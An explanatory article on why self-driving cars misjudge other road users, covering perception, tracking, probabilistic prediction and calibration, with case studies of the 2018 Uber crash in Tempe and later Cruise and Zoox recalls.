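# Why self-driving cars misjudge other road users: perception and prediction failures in interactive traffic

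## How a self-driving car sees, tracks and predicts

A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task while the system is switched on. Some companies now run these cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered more than 170 million miles this way by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (2026), a talk by Tsui, the head of its machine-learning platform.

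An ADS has to identify what is around the car now (perception) and estimate where those people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds (prediction). Another part of the system, the planner, chooses the car's own path and speed. Prediction can fail even when perception is correct. For example, the system can correctly identify the object ahead as a car but misjudge whether it will pull out.

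Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a main road at 40 mph. Ahead on the right, a hatchback waits at the mouth of a side street, its nose a little over the line. There is no traffic light, and the hatchback's driver may let the self-driving car pass or pull out first.

### From sensor readings to a driving path

A Waymo car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. These sensors produce images and a cloud of distance measurements many times a second. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's software matches the lidar measurements to the corresponding camera pixels. This gives each object a precise position in three dimensions.

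Detection finds the pixels and points that belong to the hatchback and puts a box around them, with a position, size and heading. Classification labels the box "car". Tracking then links it to earlier boxes, so that the system has one object with a speed and a history instead of a new hatchback every tenth of a second. The history matters here because a single image can't distinguish a stationary car from one that is creeping forward.

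The prediction stage combines these histories with a map of the lanes and junctions. *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* (Amazon Science, 2024 or earlier) describes software from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that forecasts up to about eight seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second. At 40 mph, a car covers roughly 140 metres in eight seconds. The planner receives a set of possible trajectories (sequences of future positions with times) for each moving thing nearby, each weighted by how likely it is. It then picks a trajectory for the car itself, and a control stage turns that into steering, braking and acceleration.

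CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a repost of the company's own article, still describes Zoox's system in roughly these terms, listing localization (working out where the car is), perception, prediction, planning and control. Zoox adds a separate collision check, which uses its own perception to assess whether the planned trajectory is safe and can intervene if it isn't.

Some systems pass a grid from stage to stage instead of a list of objects. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, describe how perception in these systems divides the road into cells and estimates how likely each cell is to contain something, and prediction forecasts how the grid will change. They also point out a drawback of separate stages, which is that each one filters what it passes on. If the detector finds evidence of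 a cyclist behind the hatchback but the evidence is too weak to pass its threshold, it drops the cyclist, and the prediction stage and the planner receive no information that one might be there.

This is one reason developers have moved towards training the whole chain together. The training uses errors in the final driving path to correct every component, so the early components learn to keep whatever information helps with driving. In older systems, a programmer chose what to record about the hatchback: its type, its speed, perhaps its turn signal. A system trained as a whole can learn to keep other details that the programmer didn't think to include.

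The term "end-to-end" has more than one meaning. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, says that it describes how a system is trained, not how it is designed, and that a system with separate modules can also be trained end-to-end. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish monolithic networks, which go straight from sensor data to a plan, from modular ones, whose recognisable stages are trained jointly. In the narrower sense, which is more helpful for thinking about prediction, an end-to-end system is trained to go from sensor data to a driving path, with no separately built prediction stage that the planner must use.

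By that standard, Waymo's current design is somewhere in the middle. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a second, built with Google's Gemini model, that interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a "world decoder", which forecasts other road users' behaviour and also generates the car's own trajectory. Waymo trains all of this end to end but keeps explicit objects so that it can check them. A separate layer on the car verifies the trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo doesn't say how far the chosen trajectory depends on the explicit forecasts.

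Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, present their systems as single networks. Understanding AI suspects that both companies exaggerate the difference from Waymo, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". There are research designs in between as well. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMotion*, use one network for simulation, prediction and planning, but when it plans it first forecasts everyone else and then builds the car's own path around those forecasts. (It starts from past positions and a map, so perception has already happened.)

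The practical drawback of a purely monolithic network is that it produces no forecast for engineers to inspect. If the car brakes late for the hatchback, they can't look up the predicted probability that the hatchback would pull out. We need closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next, to tell whether such systems nevertheless drive better.

### Why a forecast is harder to check than a label

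An annotator can look at a recording of the side street and label the hatchback "car". If a second annotator disagrees, they can zoom in on the recording to see which of them is wrong.

The recording shows the annotator that the hatchback waited, but it doesn't show how close the driver came to pulling out. A forecast of a 30% chance of pulling out is compatible with that recording, and so is a forecast of 5%. Testing the model's forecasts requires collecting many similar moments and checking whether cars pulled out in about 30% of the cases where the model gave 30%. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

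Prediction is difficult partly because a driver's next move depends on what they intend. The hatchback's driver may be in a hurry, or may be waiting for a passenger and have no interest in the gap. Sensors detect only outward signs, such as a slow creep forward, and a driver may creep forward whether or not they then take the gap.

The other part is that the self-driving car itself affects what other drivers do. If it slows down, the hatchback's driver may take that as an invitation. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the forecast influences what the car does, which influences what others do, which changes what the car perceives at the next step. Recognition has no such loop, because labelling the hatchback a car doesn't affect whether it is one.

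For these reasons the sensible output is a probability distribution over trajectories. Write *H* for the hatchback's future trajectory, *o* for the recent motion of everyone in the scene and *m* for the map. The prediction stage then has to estimate

p(*H* | *o*, *m*)

which reads as "the probability of each possible future for the hatchback, given the recent motion and the map". In practice many models represent this as a small number of modes, or distinct possible outcomes, each with a weight and some spread around it. For the hatchback the weights might be 0.65 for waiting, 0.30 for pulling out and 0.05 for edging forward and then stopping. (These numbers, and the others for this scene, are invented.)

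A single best guess can be unrealistic or leave out other possible outcomes. Suppose the hatchback does pull out, and is equally likely to turn left or right. If a model must give one trajectory and is penalised for its average distance from the true path, its best answer is the average of the two turns, which sends the hatchback straight across the road into the fence opposite. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros et al., 2025) lists this kind of merger as one form of mode collapse, a model's failure to output some of the possible outcomes. In the other form, the model outputs only the most likely outcome. For the hatchback that would be "waits", and the planner would receive no prediction covering the 35% of cases in which it moves.

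### Marginal, joint and conditional prediction

If the scene also includes a cyclist riding along the edge of the main road and about to cross the mouth of the side street, the two road users' movements will depend on each other. There are several ways to forecast them.

Marginal prediction forecasts each road user separately. The model might give the hatchback a 30% chance of pulling out and the cyclist a 70% chance of riding on without braking. Both numbers can be correct, but combining them causes problems because a planner with two separate forecasts can only multiply them. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, writes the marginal case as this product, p(*H*) × p(*C*), where *C* is the cyclist's trajectory. Multiplying gives a 21% chance that the hatchback pulls out and the cyclist rides on without braking, which would be a collision.

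Joint prediction forecasts the combinations directly, as p(*H*, *C* | *o*, *m*). It might look like this:

| | Cyclist rides on | Cyclist brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchback pulls out | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Hatchback waits | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The rows and columns still add up to the same 30% and 70%, but the chance of both road users going at once is 1% instead of 21%, because each is watching the other. A planner that multiplied the two separate probabilities would brake for a crash that the two will almost certainly avoid.

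Marginal models use everyone's past motion, so the hatchback's forecast can reflect that a cyclist is approaching. But they don't model how the cyclist's future motion and the hatchback's are related. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, 2025) describes them as in effect averaging over what the others might do.

But joint prediction takes a lot of computation. If ten road users have three possible movements each, there are 59,049 combinations, and Hugenholtz and colleagues point out that predicting all of them is infeasible in busy scenes. Models that forecast each road user separately are also easier to train and tend to cover the range of individual movements better. A joint model can also get the interaction wrong. Hugenholtz and colleagues tested four models on pairs of vehicles whose paths were about to cross or merge, taken from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. In some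 cases, the models still predicted that the wrong vehicle would go first just before the outcome became physically inevitable.

Conditional prediction accounts for the self-driving car's own plan, *E*, so the forecast becomes p(*H*, *C* | *E*, *o*, *m*). The hatchback might have a 5% chance of pulling out if the self-driving car holds 40 mph, but a 60% chance if the self-driving car slows to 20 mph and opens a gap. The earlier figure of 30% averaged over situations like these, so it isn't much use for deciding whether to slow down.

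Networks that can predict how other road users will respond to a self-driving car's plan have existed since at least 2021. *Scene Transformer* (2021) presented a network design that scored well on tests of both marginal and joint prediction. The same trained model could also make conditional forecasts when given the self-driving car's future trajectory. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) described a network that takes each candidate plan as input and predicts a set of possible reactions. The planner can then compare plans by the reactions they are likely to provoke.

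Because the planner uses these forecasts to choose a plan, it will favour plans that other road users are predicted to accommodate. If the model overestimates how readily people give way, the planner will choose plans that depend on that error, and the car will push into gaps that nobody meant to leave.

### Where it goes wrong

Much of the public evidence about real failures comes from recall reports, known as "Part 573" filings. In these, a manufacturer tells the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about a safety defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires the manufacturer to write the report and submit a first version within five working days of deciding that the defect affects safety. The report must include a description and a chronology but not an independent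 finding of cause, so any explanation of a crash in it is the company's own.

A self-driving car may fail to detect a hatchback because a parked van hides it from the sensors, which engineers call occlusion. The car's tracker may also lose an object it had already detected. Zoox reported a defect of this second kind in May 2025, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The company said that a Zoox car that was stopped or barely moving could, in rare circumstances, set off without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. Better prediction would not have helped, because the system can't predict the movements of a person it no longer detects.

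In other cases the system tracks the object but gets its motion wrong. If the hatchback is towing a trailer, the tracker may follow the car accurately but misjudge the trailer, which swings through a different arc and arrives later. The tracker may also overestimate the speed of a car that is only creeping. Every forecast then starts from an incorrect estimate of motion, however good the prediction model is.

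A forecast can also be too confident. The system correctly identifies the object and its current motion, and may even include the true outcome among its modes, but it puts nearly all the weight on another mode. Zoox again gives the plainest account of this, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Another vehicle edges out of a driveway towards the Zoox car's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, Zoox wrote, its car might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep coming, plan its path on that basis and be unable to respond in time. The forecast should have put the weight on the vehicle stopping, the mode that got 0.05 in the similar, invented side-street scene. This diagnosis is Zoox's own. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA (2025) restated the problem and asked Zoox to check the wording against its own records.

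Finally, the planner can misuse a good forecast. Suppose the prediction stage correctly gives the hatchback a 30% chance of pulling out, but the planner acts only on the most likely outcome. The car keeps its speed until it can no longer stop, and about three times in ten the hatchback pulls out. A recall from December 2025 may be an example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox reported that its cars had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections and could stop in front of oncoming traffic. That sounds like a planning fault, though a bad forecast could also cause a car to cross a line.

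The size of a forecasting error is a poor guide to how much harm it does to the car's plan. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, showed this in a small simulation of two vehicles meeting head-on. They compared two forecasts, one veering into the car's path and the other veering away. Both were equally far from what actually happened, so a score based only on distance would have rated them the same. A measure of how strongly each forecast affected the car's plan was 0.90 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

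These failures can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. In April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind, according to a chronology the company filed with NHTSA. Any of several errors could have caused the same braking. The tracker might have placed the cyclist too close or got the bicycle's speed wrong. The forecast might have overestimated the chance of a swerve, or the planner might have braked too hard for a small risk of one.

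## Tempe, 2018: how changing labels spoiled a prediction

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. We can trace the failure step by step because Uber gave the car's data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels the software gave Herzberg and the paths it predicted for her, from first detection until impact.

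The car was a modified Volvo XC90 travelling at about 44 mph in the right of two through lanes, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. Street lights lit the road. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. She had to walk past the start of two left-turn lanes and across the left through lane before reaching the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
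|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None (first detection, by radar) |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None (first detection by lidar) |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left through lane | None |
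| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Alert sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
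| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

The car slowed slightly before the impact because it was about to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The system first detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres) away but never labelled her a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of its forecasts put her in the car's path.

### From label to forecast

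Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". The label determined the object's goal, meaning where the software predicted it would go. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to follow that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The software treated such an object as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

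The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to produce several possible trajectories. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical attachment to the investigation, explains that each time the label changed, the software no longer considered that history, so it in effect treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared in the road.

A pedestrian label would have helped only if it had lasted. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber hadn't included jaywalking as a possible goal. But as long as it kept labelling someone a pedestrian, it could predict that they would cross by extending their observed movement.

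IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB final report supports that reading, but the report's analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians and never assigned them the goal of crossing midblock. If the analysis is right, the missing goal was a separate weakness from the changing labels, and a correct label would not have guaranteed a correct forecast.

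### What four positions reveal

We can estimate Herzberg's walking speed from the NTSB measurements of the road. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the edge of the median. She had just entered the left through lane 1.7 seconds later, and that lane begins about 20 feet from the edge. That gives roughly 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walk.

Suppose a tracker measures her distance from the median every half second. (These readings are invented to match that speed.)

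| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median (metres) | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Her crossing speed is the distance covered divided by the time:

(5.7 − 3.0) / 1.5 = 1.8 metres per second

The car's lane lies between about 10.2 and 14.3 metres from the median. At her current speed, she will enter it in (10.2 − 5.7) / 1.8 = 2.5 seconds. The car will reach her line of travel in about 4.1 seconds, when she will be 5.7 + (1.8 × 4.1) ≈ 13.1 metres across and still in the car's lane. Four positions are therefore enough to predict the collision in time to avoid it, because the car is nearly 80 metres away and could stop in a little over 40 metres, even within the braking limits that Uber had set.

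Now suppose that the label changes at the fourth reading and the tracker discards the first three. It has only one position, 5.7 metres, and no elapsed time, so the same formula gives 0/0. The software has to predict her motion from the label instead. It predicts that she will stay at 5.7 metres if the label is "other", or travel along a lane parallel to the car if it is "vehicle", and neither forecast brings her to 10.2 metres.

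New readings arrive quickly, but a short history gives a poor estimate of speed. If each position may be wrong by 10 centimetres, two readings a tenth of a second apart can give a speed that is wrong by 2 metres per second, more than the pedestrian's walking speed. Over 1.5 seconds, the same position errors make the speed wrong by only about 0.13 metres per second.

The resets probably don't explain everything, though. From 2.6 until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software kept the bicycle label and went on predicting that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, although she must have walked nearly two metres sideways in that time. It seems to have given more weight to the assumption that bicycles follow lanes than to her movement. This is an inference from the table, and the NTSB warns that the predictions depended on more factors than the table lists.

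### Why nothing else prevented the crash

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, followed by Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators. It didn't list the software. It covered the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path in the findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber should have managed. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

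The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then it suppressed braking for one second. It was programmed to do this whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. Uber had added this pause because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

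The pause may have made less difference than one would expect. A rough calculation from the NTSB figures suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low or mid 30s, because the limits also made the brakes come on slowly. The 4.4 seconds before the pause mattered more, because the system had detected Herzberg but had not yet determined that the car would hit her.

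The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing gave her time to walk clear. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

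The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. It also stressed that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at noticing failures when they are rare. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

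Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017. It then combined their jobs into one so it could run more cars, while other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019). Cameras in Uber's cars faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB's list of contributing factors also included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

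### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it treated crossing midblock as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber had also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car carried two people again, and a new camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

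The NTSB asked Uber what difference the technical changes would have made in Tempe, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result comes from Uber's own simulation. It also doesn't show how much the preserved history helped, because the new version included other changes and labelled her correctly so early that the rule about label changes may hardly have mattered.

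### How newer trackers handle a change of label

Labels still changed often enough in later systems to be a problem. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, found that, in 1,118 hours of Lyft driving data, 2.1% of road users changed label while the car was observing them. Most switched between "unknown" and a known type, but about 14,500 switched from one known type to another. In one case, the system labelled a pedestrian as a car while the person was right next to the self-driving car, waiting to cross. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, which means many of the wrong labels were more than momentary.

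One remedy is to keep an object's motion estimate when its label changes. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which carries forward an estimate of an object's position and velocity and corrects it with each new measurement. The Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software, describes a tracker that runs a pedestrian filter and a bicycle filter simultaneously so that an object can switch between the two labels. TIER IV, a company that develops the same software, has published settings that use this combined tracker for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. The tracker would suit someone pushing a bicycle, but the labels in Tempe also included "vehicle" and "other", which it doesn't cover.

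*SDVTracker* (2021), a tracker for self-driving vehicles, similarly runs several motion models at once and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. Other designs deal with the label directly. MathWorks, which sells a toolbox for building trackers, describes "class fusion", in which the tracker keeps an estimate of each object's label over time and reconciles conflicting labels on the same track. *Disjoint Tracking and Classification*, an example from the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, estimates an object's category and its motion with separate models.

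Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, argues that traditional trackers are also limited because they use only the immediately previous state. The company has seen them fail after detection errors and occlusions, and it favours models that learn from data how to track. No method of preserving history across labels helps if the tracker loses the object altogether, as in a later case involving a fallen scooter rider. We also can't tell from these published designs which method a given robotaxi uses.

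The prediction stage can also account for uncertainty about the label. The model from Ivanovic and colleagues receives the probability of every label at each moment, rather than only the most likely label, along with the object's motion history. If the classification shifts between pedestrian and bicycle, the forecast can reflect both possibilities without starting again. They report better forecasts when labels are uncertain and no loss of accuracy overall. But this depends on the classifier's probabilities reflecting that uncertainty. In the Lyft data, the classifier nearly always gave one label almost all the probability, even for road users whose label then changed.

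The same problem affects estimates of position and speed. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that most forecasting methods use only the most likely values from perception and ignore their uncertainty, which frequently makes the predictions overconfident. They trained their forecasting model so that the uncertainty in its predictions better matched the uncertainty in perception's measurements.

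## San Francisco 2022 and Las Vegas 2025: acting on one confident prediction

The Uber software in Tempe kept changing its forecast of where Elaine Herzberg was going. In two later crashes, robotaxis from Cruise and Zoox instead relied on one prediction of what another driver would do. Each car chose its path based on that prediction and couldn't avoid a collision when the driver did something else. Each company described its crash in a recall report, and neither reported trouble detecting or tracking the other vehicle.

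### A left turn on Geary Boulevard

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was heading east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco. Police told The Drive that it had three passengers, all in the back seat. At Spruce Street the car began an unprotected left turn, with a green light but no green arrow, while oncoming traffic also had a green light. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the other direction at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. It was in the rightmost lane, which was only for buses and vehicles turning right.

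A right turn would have taken the Prius into Spruce Street, which the Cruise car was also entering. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the Cruise car predicted that the Prius would make this turn, directly into its path. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the car stopped partway through its turn. The Prius then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. People in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries, according to Cruise's crash report to the California authorities, available as the AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022).

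The Prius's lane was good evidence that it would turn right, but its speed should have made a turn look less likely. A car rounding a curve of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. If the right turn had a radius of 12 metres, taking it at 40 mph would require about 2.7 g, and ordinary tyres on a dry road manage about 1 g. The Prius would have had to slow to roughly 24 mph to make the turn. It may still have had room to brake, since Cruise didn't say how far away it was when the forecast was made, or whether it was already slowing. The Tempe software seems to have relied too much on the lane in a similar way, since it kept predicting that a "bicycle" would follow its lane while Herzberg walked across it.

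Cruise's filing gives no probabilities, so we can't tell whether the software assigned the turn a probability near 100%, or assigned it a modest probability and braked anyway.

### Cruise's defence and NHTSA's description

Cruise argued that its car had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision. It said that the turn lane reasonably indicated the Prius would turn right, and that the Prius changed direction only after the Cruise car had braked. Cruise also cited the police report, which found the Prius to be the "party at most fault" because of its lane and speed. Cruise counted only one such incident in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns.

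One event in 123,560 turns is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 22,000. A bigger problem with this count is that most of those turns presumably involved no speeding car in a turn lane. Cruise did not report how often the software met a car like this one or how often it got the path wrong, and we would need both numbers to judge the forecasting.

Cruise's software fix is also hard to reconcile with its defence. On 6 July it released software that improved the car's predictions, and it determined that this version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. If so, the car had a third option, at least if it had predicted better a little earlier. Cruise didn't describe this path, which might have been to complete the turn or to wait for the Prius to pass.

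As Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, NHTSA gave a shorter description, saying that the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little to a road user's sudden change of path. Cruise admitted almost the same thing in its filing, but added that the road user was speeding and misusing a lane. It left the entry for the cause of the defect blank.

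Cruise and NHTSA also disagreed about whether Cruise had to file a report. Cruise called its report voluntary. In the attached *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), it said that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the right way to inform the public, and that Cruise had agreed "in deference to the agency's position". NHTSA said the law required the filing.

The recall covered 80 cars. After the crash, Cruise stopped all driverless unprotected left turns and reduced the area its cars could drive in, then gradually brought the turns back with the new software. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, its first involving a Cruise vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

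### A driveway in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving in Las Vegas when a passenger car approached its lane from the side. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes Zoox's account of what followed. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered to the right. Instead, the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard, but the vehicles still collided, causing minor damage and no injuries.

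Zoox's account doesn't explain why the robotaxi steered right. A possible inference is that the car was coming from the right and the robotaxi meant to pass behind it. In that case, the car would have cleared the space if it had continued into the lane. Because it stopped, the robotaxi was steering towards a space that the car still occupied.

Zoox's descriptions of the car's movement differ. In its public account, Zoox said the car was "quickly approaching" the lane. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes a vehicle that "incrementally encroaches" from a perpendicular driveway and then halts, and NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025) also describes the movement as "slowly" made. The recall report covers a class of situations, so it needn't match the crash in every detail. But the difference matters because a driver who creeps forward is already showing some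 hesitation, which makes near-certainty that they will pull out harder to defend.

Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later it concluded, from simulation and analysis, that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed driving in areas with lower maximum speeds. It had confirmed the root cause by 11 April and updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. Zoox didn't explain what had made the prediction "inaccurately confident" or what the update changed, and it didn't publish the probabilities involved. Such figures would also help in judging the "high confidence" manoeuvres of Avride, another robotaxi developer.

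### How overconfidence changes the plan

A simplified version of the driveway scene, with invented numbers, shows how a wrong probability can lead to a wrong choice. This is not Zoox's explanation of its crash. Suppose the planner can either steer behind a creeping car or brake. Steering carries no penalty if the creeping car proceeds, but causes a collision with a penalty of 100 if that car stops. Braking carries a penalty of 10 either way, for the delay, the discomfort and the risk that someone hits the robotaxi from behind.

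| Plan | Cost if the car proceeds | Cost if it stops | Expected cost if the chance of stopping is 0.02 | Expected cost if the chance is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer round | 0 | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| Brake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If *q* is the chance that the car stops, steering has an expected penalty of 100*q*, so the planner should steer only if *q* is below 0.1. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 but the model estimates it at 0.02. The planner compares 2 with 10 and steers, although the true expected penalty is 30. In 100 such encounters, it would hit the other car about 30 times.

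Many forecasting errors would do no harm here. If the model estimated 0.6 when the true probability was 0.3, the planner would brake either way. An error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, which depends on the penalties assigned to each outcome. If the penalty for a collision were 1,000 instead of 100, the planner should steer only when *q* was below 0.01. The worse the possible crash, the more the decision depends on small probabilities, which are hard to check because it takes hundreds of similar encounters to tell a true 1% from a true 3%.

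A planner that acts only on the most likely outcome would steer even if the forecast correctly gave a 30% chance of stopping. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes such planners as widely used because they are simple and fast. They rely on frequent replanning to correct a wrong guess.

Replanning helps only while the car still has room to do something different. At higher speeds, it has much less. A car's stopping distance is

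*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. Assume a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit that Uber had set in Tempe.

| | 25 mph | 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the brakes act | 5.6 m | 8.9 m |
| Braking distance | 8.9 m | 22.8 m |
| Total | 14.5 m | 31.8 m |

If the other car stops 25 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph, the robotaxi can stop with about 10 metres to spare. At 40 mph, it would still be doing about 22 mph when it reached the car. The same wrong forecast therefore leads to hard braking at the lower speed and a collision at the higher one, which could be why Zoox found the problem only above 40 mph. But its forecasts may also have been worse at those speeds, and its recall report doesn't separate the two effects.

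### Measuring and correcting overconfidence

To measure calibration, developers can sort a model's forecasts into groups by their stated probability. *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) lists the usual summary, expected calibration error. This is the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*o* − *f*|

*n* is the number of cases in a group, *N* is the total number of cases, *f* is the group's average forecast and *o* is the share of cases in which the event occurred. The table below shows 1,000 invented encounters with creeping cars.

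| Forecast chance of stopping | Encounters | Share that stopped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 350 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The calibration error is (0.35 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 0.28) = 0.021, or about 2%. This average is low because risky forecasts are a small share of the total. But the planner in the earlier example would steer only in the 50 encounters in the last row, and the car would stop in 15 of them.

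The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a stop as 1 and no stop as 0. If the car stops, a forecast of 0.02 gives a squared error of 0.96, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 0.3. The Brier score also penalises a model that gives every creeping car the same average probability. Such a model can have a calibration error of zero even though its forecasts don't distinguish drivers who will stop from those who won't.

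Researchers have often neglected these checks. *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of flying obstacles, points out that when a predictor gives several possible paths, most studies assess their probabilities only indirectly, for instance by measuring how close the best path came to the real one. Wang and colleagues also found that calibration had received far less attention than uncertainty in general.

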